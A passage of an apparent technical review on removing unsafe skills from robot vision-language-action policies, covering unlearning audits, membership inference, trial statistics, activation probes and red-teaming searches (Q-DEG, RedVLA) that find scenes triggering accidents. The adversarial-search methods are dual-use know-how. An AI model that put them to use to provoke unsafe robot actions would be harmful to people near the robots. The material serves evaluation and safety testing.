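Li and colleagues trained policies on all 130 demonstrations, then tried to remove the effect of the 30 unsafe ones with two methods, redirect and gradient ascent. Redirect targeted the moments where the safe and unsafe demonstrations differ. As a control, they used plain fine-tuning on the other 100 demonstrations, since extra training on clean data might help by itself. They also retrained a policy on only those 100 as the reference. In this audit, an edit succeeds if the edited policy matches the reference,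 even where the reference performs the task badly.

### The behaviour axis

To measure behaviour, they gave the edited and retrained policies the same recorded observations and calculated how far apart their actions were. They used the average difference among three independently retrained ACT policies as the floor, rather than zero, because even policies trained on the same data disagree when their random seeds differ. An edited policy at this floor is as close to a retrained policy as retrained policies are to each other. *AI Engram* (2026) similarly compares image classifiers retrained with different seeds to find the best score an unlearning method could realistically reach.

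They also divided each unwanted demonstration into four parts: the approach, the branch where it departs from a clean demonstration, the moments just after the branch, and the tail. The table gives the average difference from the retrained ACT policy in each part, in the arm's raw joint units.

| Part of the demonstration | Floor | Unedited | Redirect | Gradient ascent, 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
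| Approach | 2.83 | 4.48 | 4.10 | 9.90 |
| Branch | 1.81 | 3.99 | 3.45 | 8.01 |
| Just after | 2.01 | 13.25 | 7.21 | 19.26 |
| Tail | 7.27 | 16.51 | 15.90 | 29.12 |

At the branch, redirect closed about 25 percent of the gap between the unedited policy and the floor, calculated as (3.99 − 3.45) / (3.99 − 1.81). Li and colleagues report this figure as their main result. By the same calculation, it closed 54 percent of the gap just after the branch, but only 7 percent in the tail. Gradient ascent moved the policy away from the reference in all four parts.

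The separate floors matter because comparing redirect's 3.45 at the branch with the average floor across all parts, 3.77, would have put it within the normal range for retrained policies.

The result also depends on how many of the planned steps are measured. ACT plans 50 steps at a time, but this robot carried out only the first 25 before planning again. Over all 50 steps, redirect closed 75 percent of the gap at the branch, three times as much as over the steps the robot performed. The ranking of the edits was the same either way.

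### Membership inference on robot policies

The evidence axis is about whether someone can still tell that the policy was trained on the removed demonstrations. Membership inference can test this because a network usually has lower error on examples it was trained on.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic study of membership inference on VLAs in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0.5 on half of the demonstrations in each of four LIBERO task sets, then tried to tell that half from the other. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example ranks above a randomly chosen outside example, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

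For single instants, comparing OpenVLA's generated action with the recorded one gave an average AUC of 0.92. Using token probabilities, which requires more access to the model, gave 0.81. When averaged over whole demonstrations, both tests separated the two halves almost perfectly, and comparing actions worked nearly as well on π0.5. Having a recording and being able to query the policy may therefore be enough to establish that the recording was in the training data. On OpenVLA, even the smoothness of the generated movements gave an AUC of 0.999, but on the other two models it was only slightly better than guessing.

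Increasing the number of bins for OpenVLA's actions from 64 to 512 lowered the AUC of the test based on token probabilities from 0.91 to 0.76, while the AUC of the test based on the actions themselves stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. An evaluator who measures only token loss can therefore underestimate the evidence in the actions.

Evidence that a demonstration was used in training appears early and is hard to remove without making the robot worse at its tasks. On one task set, OpenVLA's membership AUC for single instants rose from 0.50 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000. Task success rose from 60 percent at 1,000 steps to about 70 percent later. Of the defences that Peng and colleagues tried, randomly switching off parts of the network while it ran gave one of the better compromises, with an AUC of 0.72 and 67 percent success. Adding noise to the actions or rounding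 them sharply reduced success. Near-perfect membership scores therefore seem normal for a VLA fine-tuned on a few hundred demonstrations, whatever they teach.

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind using the training loss. For each demonstration, they averaged the policy's loss over 64 frames, then compared the 30 removed demonstrations with ten similar recordings that no policy had trained on. They report a ranking score, which is the AUC, and a loss level, which is the policy's average loss on the removed demonstrations divided by the average for retrained policies. A loss level of 1 means the two averages match.

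The retrained ACT policies had an average ranking score of 0.639, although they had trained on neither group. With so few recordings, chance could explain this score. When Li and colleagues regrouped the recordings at random, scores from 0.24 to 0.76 were within the normal range. They therefore compared each edited policy with 0.639 instead of 0.5, and treated differences below about 0.1 as noise.

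| ACT policy | Ranking score | Loss level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.639 | 1 |
| Unedited | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirect | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 300 steps | 0.557 | 1.59 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 0.533 | 1.83 |

### Why a ranking score cannot detect overshoot

Gradient ascent went too far. After 300 steps, the policy's error on the removed demonstrations was 59 percent higher than that of policies that had never trained on them. The ranking score alone would suggest that gradient ascent had simply removed the evidence that the policy had trained on these demonstrations.

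The ranking score does not detect this because it depends only on the order of the losses. Suppose a retrained policy has losses of 0.4 and 0.5 on two removed demonstrations, and 0.3 and 0.6 on two outside recordings. The removed demonstration has the lower loss in two of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. If an edited policy's losses are all twice as high, the order and the AUC are the same, but the edited policy predicts these movements far worse than the retrained one. Li and colleagues prove that any change that preserves the order of the losses leaves every ranking score unchanged.

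Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that an unusually high error on an example can reveal that the model was made to forget it. This overshoot shows that the edited policy differs from a retrained one, but it does not prove that the original memory survives.

A test that flags both unusually low and unusually high losses detects the problem. Li and colleagues ran one that measures how many standard deviations a policy's loss on each demonstration is from the losses of five retrained policies. Retrained policies scored between −1.7 and 2.0. The unedited policy scored −14.4 and the redirected one −10.8, so both fitted the removed demonstrations unusually well. Gradient ascent scored −3.1 at 200 steps and +10.3 at 300, so it crossed the normal range between the two versions they tested. This test also relies on losses, and an auditor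 who examined the network's internal activations might reach a different conclusion.

Combining the two axes gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the audit finds | Example on ACT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural repair | Actions move towards the reference, but the ranking score still identifies the removed demonstrations | Redirect |
| Ranking accepted | The ranking score matches that of retrained policies | Gradient ascent, 200 steps |
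| Overshoot | The loss level is above that of retrained policies | Gradient ascent, 300 steps |
| Joint consistency | Actions, ranking score and loss level all match | None |

These outcomes can overlap. Gradient ascent at 300 steps passes the ranking test but also overshoots, so the ranking result means little by itself. A badly damaged policy can also pass. In the robomimic comparison, the EU-k method came within 0.008 of the retrained policies' ranking score, although its policy could no longer do the task.

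### One test for both axes

When the three numbers are checked separately, people can disagree about how close is close enough. Li and colleagues therefore combined them into one test of whether an edited ACT policy can be distinguished from a group of retrained ones. They trained 19 policies on the same 100 clean demonstrations, changing only the random seed.

For each policy, the test uses three quantities:

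- the difference between its actions and those of the retrained policies at the branch;
- |log(loss level)|, which treats a loss level of 0.5 and one of 2 as equally far from 1;
- |ranking score − 0.639|.

It divides each quantity by its normal spread among the retrained policies, so that all three are on a common scale, and keeps the largest. The result measures how atypical the policy is. A policy that matches the reference on two quantities but not on the third still gets a high score. Each of the 19 retrained policies receives a score in the same way, by comparison with the other 18. Then

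p = (1 + number of retrained policies at least as atypical as the edited one) / (19 + 1).

If four of the 19 retrained policies were at least as atypical as the edited one, p would be 5/20, or 0.25. If none were, p would be 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest value the test can reach with 19 retrained policies. With only five, the lowest possible value would be 1/6, so the test could never reject at the usual 0.05 threshold. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 retrained policies.

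The edited ACT policies and the unedited one all had p = 0.05, so the underlying scores, where higher means more atypical, are more informative. The retrained policies scored between 0.4 and 3.3, Redirect 16 to 18, the unedited policy 31 and gradient ascent 21 to 57. Even the best edit was almost five times as atypical as the most atypical retrained policy, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, even though Li and colleagues tested nine versions.

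The test can refute a claim of removal but cannot prove one. A high p would mean only that the test found no difference in these three quantities. The edited policy might still behave differently in other situations, or a better membership test might identify the removed demonstrations.

The same asymmetry applies to the formal definition of unlearning, in which ε limits how different edited and retrained models may be. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) estimate ε from how well an auditor can tell the two apart. When δ is zero and the auditor misclassifies 5 percent of each kind, the estimate is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A weak auditor gives a low estimate however poor the edit is, so they try many decision rules and keep the most successful. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to put a lower bound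 on ε. For methods without a mathematical guarantee, the bound was regularly in the tens or higher. Such models are far from equivalent to retrained ones, since even an ε of 10 lets the probability of an outcome differ by a factor of about 22,000.

### Trials on the real arm

Li and colleagues then ran ten policies on the arm for 20 trials each, using the same 20 starting positions of the cup for every policy. The experimenters scored the 200 videos in random order without knowing which policy each showed.

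| Policy | ACT: successes | ACT: ranking score | π0.5: successes | π0.5: ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 20 of 20 | 0.639 | 19 of 20 | 0.558 |
| Redirect | 18 of 20 | 1.000 | 17 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuned | 9 of 20 | 1.000 | 18 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 of 20 | varied with the number of steps | 8 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Unedited | 5 of 20 | 1.000 | 2 of 20 | 1.000 |

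The redirected policies came close to the retrained ones in these trials, but the membership test separated the removed demonstrations from the outside recordings perfectly. A buyer who watched the robot would conclude that the edit had worked, even though a demonstrator who had withdrawn consent could show that the policy still carried evidence of their recordings. The 20 trials showed no clear difference in behavior between redirect and retraining, but they are too few to establish that redirect is as good.

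Redirect raised the success rate and eliminated the swaying and knocking failures on both policies. The unedited π0.5 policy swung the arm at the end of the movement in 90 percent of trials, and swaying and knocking accounted for 17 of its 18 failures. After redirect, the remaining failures were of other kinds, such as dropping the cup short of the target. For safety, this is better evidence than the success rate because it shows that the targeted fault stopped.

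Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations alone was enough to repair π0.5 but not ACT. It may work better on large pretrained models, though two policies are too few to tell. On π0.5, it raised successes from 2 to 18 while closing only 4.6 percent of the gap in recorded actions. A small change at the right moment can evidently prevent the accident, but the behaviour axis barely registers it because it averages over many recorded moments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of their offline measures predicted what the robot would do.

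The arm's movements also differed with the policy's training data. The retrained π0.5 policy released the cup at an average base angle of 15.1 degrees and the unedited one at 11.3 degrees. This angle alone separated their rollouts with an AUC of 0.958. For the redirected policy, the AUC fell to 0.634. But the grasp angle varied much more in every policy that had trained on the 130 demonstrations than in the retrained one, and none of the edits corrected this. The variation did no obvious harm, since success depended on the release.

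Whether the wrong release appeared also depended on where the cup started. The unedited π0.5 policy succeeded at two of the 20 positions, and the wrong release did not appear at either. A tester who used only those two positions would have missed the unsafe mode, which was still in the policy's weights.

These trials cover only one task family on one type of arm. Li and colleagues also tested the policies one after another instead of mixing them in random order, so any change in the equipment during a session could have favoured one policy. The ACT session also had an equipment fault and a 29-minute gap while the unedited policy was running. Li and colleagues have published a plan for interleaved trials over several sessions, which would remove this source of doubt.

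### Why the traces survive a repair

The two axes give different results because the edit mainly changes the policy's loss on a small part of each demonstration, while the membership test's ranking score averages over the whole demonstration. The branch, where the wrong release begins, makes up only 8.6 percent of the frames. There, redirect raised ACT's loss level from 0.26 to 1.07, about the same as for a retrained policy. In the tail, which makes up 37 percent of the frames, the level rose only from 0.17 to 0.20.

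Redirect changed more of the demonstration than the branch it targeted. The loss level just after the branch rose from 0.20 to 0.68, although only the branch reached the level of a retrained policy. Li and colleagues had predicted that redirect would hardly affect the frames outside the branch, and they count the prediction as confirmed, which slightly overstates how local the edit was.

Gradient ascent acts on whole demonstrations, and after 300 steps it had overshot in every part of them, with losses between 1.3 and 2.3. It disturbed the approach phase most, even though nothing was wrong with that phase.

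### Variation between training runs

An edit that works on one policy may not work on another trained in the same way. Li and colleagues repeated the ACT edits on two more policies, trained on the same 130 demonstrations with new random seeds. Redirect gave almost the same membership results every time, with a ranking score of 1.000 and a loss level of about 0.4.

Gradient ascent gave different results on the three policies, even with the same settings and number of steps. The loss levels ended at 1.83, 0.91 and 1.19, and the ranking scores at 0.533, 0.913 and 0.863. On the second policy, the loss level was close to that of a retrained policy, but the ranking score still identified the removed demonstrations. On the first, the ranking score no longer identified them, but the loss level was far from that of a retrained policy. After 300 steps of ascent, the first policy's full plans at the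 branch had also moved much further from the reference, while the other two policies' plans had moved towards it.

Li and colleagues trace much of this to the rule that stops the ascent. The method raises the loss on the removed demonstrations towards a target that it recalculates every 50 steps from the policy's losses. The target settled at 0.547, 0.362 and 0.413 on the three policies, while a retrained policy's loss was 0.461. The first target was too high, so the edit overshot. The explanation is incomplete, because the third policy also overshot slightly even though its target was below 0.461. Still, a developer can't assume that settings validated on one copy of a policy will suit another.

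### Requests with nothing local to edit

Redirect needs a branch, which is a moment when the robot is in a familiar situation and the unwanted demonstration departs from what a clean one would do. Some removal requests have none. Li and colleagues tested this with Diffusion Policy on the simulated PushT task. They mirrored 80 demonstrations, so that the robot pushed the block towards the mirror image of the goal, and added them to 206 normal ones.

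Before attempting an edit, the researchers checked each frame of the mirrored demonstrations for an action that differed from what the clean demonstrations would suggest, in a situation that resembled one found in them. With the standard settings, 15.7 percent of frames counted as part of a branch, but only 3.65 percent also showed a familiar enough situation. Stricter settings reduced that share to 0.85 and 0.19 percent. The researchers had already decided to require at least 5 percent, based on the 8.6 percent in the cup task, so they did not run redirect.

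This is because mirrored demonstrations mostly go wrong in places that clean ones never visit, so there is no clean action nearby to redirect the policy towards. An unsafe skill taught in its own setting, with no safe version of the task, would probably cause the same problem. The developer would then have to rewrite the policy's behaviour throughout or retrain it.

Gradient ascent could still run on this task, but it made a poor trade-off. At the strength chosen in advance, it raised the loss on the mirrored demonstrations by 40 to 78 percent on three policies, but success rose by an average of only 1.6 points, which is within noise. A stronger version raised success by 2.4 to 11.6 points but also raised the loss on clean demonstrations by 34 to 69 percent. The ranking score stayed above 0.96, compared with 0.534 for retrained policies.

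### What a retrained reference costs

The audit requires repeated retraining, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. Peng and colleagues needed 17 to 28 hours on four data-centre GPUs to fine-tune OpenVLA once on about 200 demonstrations. Nineteen such runs would take roughly 1,300 to 2,100 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computing for one removal request, although a well-funded company could manage it.

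Removing demonstrations from the pretraining data takes far more compute. *TBD-VLA* (2026) reports about 1,600 GPU-hours to pretrain one VLA on 160,268 demonstrations, and *LAP* (2026) reports about 50 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips for a model with 3 billion parameters. Retraining 19 models at the scale of OpenVLA's original training would take about 400,000 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues avoided repeating pretraining with π0.5 by retraining only the adapter, so their result applies only to demonstrations used to train that adapter.

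A developer who has the resources to retrain 19 policies can deploy one of them instead of an edited policy. The audit therefore makes most sense for research, where researchers can use small policies to test whether a method is trustworthy before anyone applies it to large ones. Variation between training runs limits how far such results generalize.

Kurmanji and colleagues offer a substitute for part of the reference that doesn't require retraining a model from scratch. The developer sets aside examples that resemble the forget set but were never in the training data, runs the edit while saving copies of the model, and measures the final model's error on these examples. This error estimates how well a model that had never learned from the forget set would do on it. The developer then picks the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to the estimate. In their tests on image classifiers,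 this greatly reduced what membership inference could reveal. For a robot, the method would need extra recordings of the unsafe behaviour, and it would give a target for the loss but not show how a retrained policy moves.

### Whether traces matter when the aim is safety

The retraining standard comes from research on privacy, and *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces it to a 2015 definition by Cao and Yang. A manufacturer who wants to prevent injuries may not need to meet it.

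There is a good case that traces are irrelevant to safety, because people are hurt by what a robot does, and a policy can fit old recordings closely without repeating the dangerous part of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, distinguish removing harmful effects from protecting personal data, and argue that removing harmful effects carries no privacy requirement. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* similarly suggests that people who call for unlearning often really want to stop certain outputs. By that measure, the redirected cup policies were largely a success, and their ranking score of 1.000 shows mainly that they had memorised recordings, as fine-tuned VLAs commonly do.

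Matching the reference may even be the wrong goal for safety. In tests on image classifiers, Goel and colleagues found that retraining without the harmful examples developers had identified left the harm in place, even when they had identified 80 percent of them. If the owner of the cup robot identified 24 of the 30 bad demonstrations, the retrained reference would still learn from the other six. An edited policy that matched this reference perfectly might still perform the wrong release, while a safer policy would fail the audit because it differed from the reference.

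Traces matter because they may point to behaviour that ordinary trials do not reach. In the tail of the removed demonstrations, redirect left the loss level almost unchanged, and the distance between the policy's actions and the reference was still more than twice the floor. The robot rarely reaches those situations after the edit because it now takes the right path at the branch. If someone knocked the arm into one of them, it might carry on with the old movement. Li and colleagues list this among the limits of their repair, which holds only in situations like those that normally arise when the policy runs.

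Leftover information might also help an unsafe skill return. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes models that seemed from their outputs to have forgotten the forget set, although information about it could still be recovered from their internal representations. Whether this makes relearning easier seems to vary. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of the removed content and compared them with a model that had never learned it. Every unlearned model recovered more of the content than the retrained reference did on CelebA, a set of face photographs, but less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

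A membership score measures how well a policy fits particular recordings, not how quickly it could relearn the movement, so it cannot settle this question for a robot. The breakdown by stage is probably the most useful part of the evidence axis for a safety team. It shows where in a demonstration the policy still fits the unsafe data, so an evaluator could start the robot from those stages and see what it does.

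## Testing for the skill with trials, adversarial search and internal probes

Developers who edit a large pretrained VLA seldom have a reference model retrained without the unsafe data, but they can run the edited model and count violations, meaning rollouts in which the unsafe behaviour occurs. Many rollouts without a violation put an upper limit on how often the behaviour is likely to occur, but only in situations like those tested. The skill may survive in other situations, so evaluators can also search for situations that trigger it or look for signs of it in the network's activations.

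### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose every trial carries the same unknown probability v of a violation, and no trial affects another. The probability that n trials in a row are clean is then (1 − v)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for v gives the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5 percent of the time. For more than about 20 trials, the bound is close to 3/n.

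| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate | Chance of missing a harm that 2% of starting states trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

Real-robot tests are usually near the top of this table. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) say that these tests usually have 10 to 60 trials per setting because people have to reset the scene each time. In the cup experiment by Li and colleagues, neither redirected policy showed the swaying or knocking failures in 20 trials. Even if the starting positions had been a random sample, those failures could occur in up to 13.9 percent of attempts.

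Three hundred clean trials are much stronger evidence, though perhaps not strong enough for a kitchen. With a 1 percent violation rate, a robot that hands over a knife ten times a day would offer it blade first about once every ten days. A single violation in 300 trials raises the upper bound on that rate to about 1.6 percent.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies only to the range of situations the evaluator sampled from. If every trial used the same chef's knife on a well-lit table, 300 clean handovers give no bound for a bread knife in a dim kitchen. An object's location alone can matter, as it did in the cup experiment.

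Repeating trials from a few starting states doesn't solve this. Snyder and colleagues tested towel-folding policies from five starting conditions, ten times each. That suited their aim of comparing policies, but if 2 percent of starting states trigger a harm, a test of five random states has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, however many times the evaluator repeats each one.

A robot can also pass a safety test because it did nothing. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) found an example in a simulated task of turning a cup upside down. One policy stayed in its starting pose in 89 of 200 rollouts, but it did not freeze when the researchers changed the lighting, camera positions and textures. If the task had been dangerous, the frozen rollouts would have counted as safe even though the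 robot might have moved under different visual conditions. Evaluators should therefore report the number of trials in which the robot got far enough to commit the violation, for example by picking up the knife.

Scoring errors matter more when violations are rare. The TRI team had separate reviewers check about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and found a 2.3 percent discrepancy in the success labels. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 50 and 70 percent, but they could hide a violation that occurs 1 percent of the time.

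The bound also applies only to the weights that were tested, so a developer who repeats an edit on another copy of the policy must rerun the trials.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Evaluators have to choose the stopping rule before they see any results. Suppose a policy commits a violation in 10 percent of trials, and the developer requires 20 clean trials in a row. The policy has a 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, chance of passing. If the developer allows five attempts at the test, the policy's chance of passing at least once rises to about 48 percent. Adding trials to an inconclusive comparison and then repeating an ordinary statistical test causes the same problem, because each repeat is another chance to get the desired result by luck.

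Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly during the trials, because the calculation accounts for the repeated checks. Snyder and colleagues designed one called STEP to compare two robot policies. Before the trials, the evaluator chooses α, the acceptable probability of wrongly declaring a policy better, and N, the largest number of trials to run with each policy. After each pair of trials, the evaluator applies STEP to the two success counts and either declares one policy better or runs another pair.

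The stopping rule is calculated before the first trial. The permitted risk of a false result rises by α/N at each of the N steps, reaching α at the last. For each step, the program calculates the probability of every combination of success counts, assuming the policies are equally good. It then lets the test stop at as many of these combinations as it can without exceeding the risk permitted so far.

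When the difference is large, this saves a lot of work. In the towel-folding test, one policy succeeded in 92 percent of trials and the other in 56 percent, and STEP needed only 19 of the 50 trials collected with each. Small differences still take many trials to detect. OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76 percent of 100 trials and Octo, another robot foundation model, did so in 68 percent, which was not enough to decide between them. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling a difference of that size would require planning for about 500 trials per policy.

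The comparison most like a removal test came from a simulated cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3 percent of the time. With α set at 0.01, STEP needed 225 trials with each policy to tell them apart. An evaluator faces the same difficulty in distinguishing a 3 percent violation rate from zero.

STEP works with any yes-or-no outcome, so evaluators can count violations instead of successes and use it to show that an edit made the unsafe behaviour rarer. Showing that the remaining rate is acceptable still requires a bound on that rate.

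Sequential tests also assume that conditions stay the same during the trials. The TRI team guarded against drift by running all the policies from one starting state, in random order, before moving on to the next. The operator did not know which policy was active, and matched the objects to a reference picture laid over the live camera image. The team ran 50 real rollouts for each task, policy and condition, and warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few rollouts.

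### Searching for situations that trigger the skill

Random trials are a slow way to find rare triggers. If 2 percent of starting states trigger a harm, an evaluator needs 149 random trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Red-teaming instead means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail.

The instruction is the easiest thing to vary. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), a vision-language model used a task description and the robot's camera images to write several sets of instructions for the same task. The method kept the most varied set. Policies failed on such instructions even for tasks they could perform.

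*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that moves selected points on an object's surface, tests a robot's policy on the new shape in a simulator, and makes further changes to the shapes that reduce success most. A similar search could show whether an unlearning edit tested on a knife with one handle also works on knives with other handles.

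*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DEG, a method that searches for varied scenes in which a policy fails. It keeps the instruction fixed and changes 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and the colours of the table and reflections. The policy runs four times in each simulated scene. Q-DEG also compresses the policy's activations at the start of the rollout to two numbers, which it uses to place the scene in a 100-by-100 grid. The search maximises the sum, across all cells, of the highest failure rate found in each cell. Finding the same failure again doesn't increase that sum, so the search moves towards scenes that the policy represents differently.

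The table gives each unmodified policy's task success in standard scenes, and in difficult scenes found by random changes and by Q-DEG.

| Policy | Standard scenes | Found by random changes | Found by Q-DEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 38.0% |

The researchers kept only scenes in which the policy had both succeeded and failed at least once, so these are not general failure rates. But they show that a policy can score nearly perfectly on a standard test and still fail many times in altered versions of the same scenes. Directed search helped most with π0.5, for which random changes found fewer and milder failures. For π0-FAST, the weakest policy in altered scenes, random changes were enough to find failures.

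In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for accidents rather than failed tasks. They added one object, such as something fragile or sharp, to each simulated scene, left the instruction unchanged, and adjusted the object's position up to ten times in response to the policy's movements. The targeted unsafe behaviour occurred in 65 percent of episodes with OpenVLA and 96 percent with π0.5, with four other VLAs in between. Harms caused by a single event were the easiest to provoke, at over 95 percent on average, compared with 66 percent for harms that depended on an earlier event.

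More capable policies generally had more accidents. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97 percent of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 91 percent of the altered scenes, while OpenVLA completed 77 percent and behaved unsafely in 65 percent. An edit that makes a robot clumsier could therefore appear to improve safety. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that outsiders can disrupt VLAs by altering their inputs or training data.

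None of these studies tested a policy after unlearning, and their methods would need some changes to do so. Q-DEG scores a scene zero if every rollout fails, because it needs successful rollouts for later training. A removal test should instead give the highest score to a scene that triggers the forbidden behaviour every time. If the edited policy shows no violations at first, a yes-or-no score can't guide the search, so a graded score would help, such as how closely the blade comes to pointing at the person's hand.

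The evaluator should also run the same search on the unedited policy. If the search cannot find the skill in a policy known to have it, failing to find it after the edit is weak evidence that the skill is gone. Scenes that elicit the skill from the unedited policy are a good place to start, since RedVLA's scenes often provoked accidents in policies other than the one used to find them. But those scenes usually worked best on the policy used to find them, so the search has to continue on the edited policy. It should also include empty instructions and trials that begin partway through the task.

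One repeatable trigger is enough to refute a claim of removal. A search that finds no trigger supports the claim only to the extent that it would probably have found one if it existed. Such a search also gives no upper bound on the violation rate in ordinary use, because the scenes it tests are not a random sample of that use.

Developers may also train on the failures they find, which makes those scenes useless for the next test. Zhao and colleagues kept 20 percent of their scenes out of training for this reason. After they fine-tuned π0.5 on its own successful rollouts in the other scenes, its success rate in the held-out scenes rose from 38 to 82 percent.

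### Simulators and learned world models

Searches on this scale need simulation. Q-DEG used 3,200 rollouts to test each policy, which would take up to 160 hours on a real arm at three minutes per trial.

The abstract of *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes simulation as a reliable proxy for real tests. Their system, SIMPLER, adjusts the simulated controls and images to resemble those of the real robot. Some red-teaming results have carried over well to real robots. Goel, Wang and colleagues reshaped objects in simulation, and real versions of those objects cut an arm's success rate from 90 percent to as little as 22.5 percent. In RedVLA, real arms running π0 and π0.5 succeeded at three ordinary tasks more than 90 percent of the time, but behaved unsafely in over 80 percent of trials once the researchers added hazards.

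These tests confirm that failures found in simulation can also happen on a real arm. They provide less evidence about failures the simulator misses, because researchers usually test only the simulated failures on the real arm. The TRI team ran three tasks in both settings, and two succeeded more often in reality. For one, turning a mug upright, the simulator's time limit was probably too short, since cutting off the real rollouts at the same point gave similarly low success. A safety test with that limit could miss a violation late in the task. The team could not explain the difference in the other task, which involved placing a kiwi.

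A learned world model replaces the physics program with a network trained on video. The network predicts what the cameras would show after each action, and the policy chooses its next action from the predicted images. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Veo, Google's video generator, to test the company's robot policies this way. Using a learned model could reduce the work of modelling every object by hand. But a convincing video may still be wrong about whether a cup topples or a knife slips, and whether someone gets hurt often depends on such details.

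With either kind of simulator, 10,000 clean rollouts would put the upper bound at 0.03 percent for the simulated robot, but the real robot's rate could be much higher. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding dangerous scenes that evaluators can reproduce on the real arm. A separate set of random trials on that arm can measure the rate.

### Looking for the skill inside the network

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. With h for the activations at one layer, it computes

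p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b, but not the policy, so that p is high for one kind of example and low for another, such as moments from blade-first and handle-first handovers. If the probe also separates the two kinds in rollouts it did not train on, the layer contains information that distinguishes them.

A successful probe does not show that the policy can still perform the unsafe skill. A robot has to represent which way the knife points in order to offer the handle, so a probe for blade direction should succeed even on a safe policy. Probing before the handle-first and blade-first handovers diverge helps, because the images then look alike and the probe has to rely on what the policy is about to do. But this only tests which handover the policy will choose. If an edited policy always offers the handle, the probe has no blade-first choices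 to detect, even if the policy can still perform that movement.

A negative result is also weak evidence that the information is gone. Suppose a layer's two activations were (1, 0) for blade-first handovers and (−1, 0) for handle-first ones before the edit. A probe with w = (1, 0) separates them. If the edit changes the activations to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe gives both the same score, but a new one with w = (0, 1) would still separate them. Evaluators should therefore train a new probe after the edit. Even if that probe fails, the information could be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

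Zhang and colleagues trained a more powerful detector on the activations of π0, using a network that tracks how they change over time. With false alarms limited to 10 percent, it recognised 73 percent of unsafe cases on tasks from its training data and 69 percent on new tasks. When the detector could halt the robot, unsafe behaviour on new tasks fell from 98 to 47 percent. The activations carried information about danger, but the detector missed more than a quarter of the unsafe cases, so a lack of alarms after an edit would be poor evidence that the skill was gone.

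Sparse features can be more specific. Lee and colleagues found features that were weak in clean successes and rose sharply around the moments when the robot acted as if it had grasped an object but hadn't. An evaluator could check whether such a feature still appears after an edit, but the check is uninformative if the edit trained the policy to suppress that feature, as SOUL does.

Comparing activations before and after the edit avoids having to choose a feature. The evaluator runs both policies on the same recorded images and calculates, for each layer,

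change = ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖.

A large change on the forget set and a small one on the retain set suggest that the edit reached its target without affecting much else. If the layers that produce the movement hardly change on either set, the robot may still be able to perform it. The size of the change isn't enough to tell whether the skill is gone, because a large change may have no effect on the robot's actions, and a small one in the right direction may switch it to another mode.

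Activation patching tests causation more directly. The evaluator runs the edited policy but replaces the activations at one layer with those of the original policy in the same situation. If the unsafe movement returns, the later layers can still produce it. Patching an early layer is more informative because more of the edited network then has to produce the movement. Patching the last layer would do little more than copy the original policy's action. Grant and colleagues showed that the technique works on VLAs by swapping activations between tasks, but they did not use it on an unlearned policy.

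### What a removal report should contain

The evidence a developer needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence to report | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot rarely does it in ordinary use | violations in random trials from a described range of situations, with the upper bound and the task success rate | a violation rate above the stated limit |
| Unusual situations do not bring it back | the search methods and number of rollouts, results of the same search on the unedited policy, and real-arm trials of the worst scenes | one repeatable trigger |
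| The policy has lost the ability | starts partway through the skill, activation patching, relearning tests, and trials with demonstrations given in context | the skill returns with less help than a policy that never had it would need |
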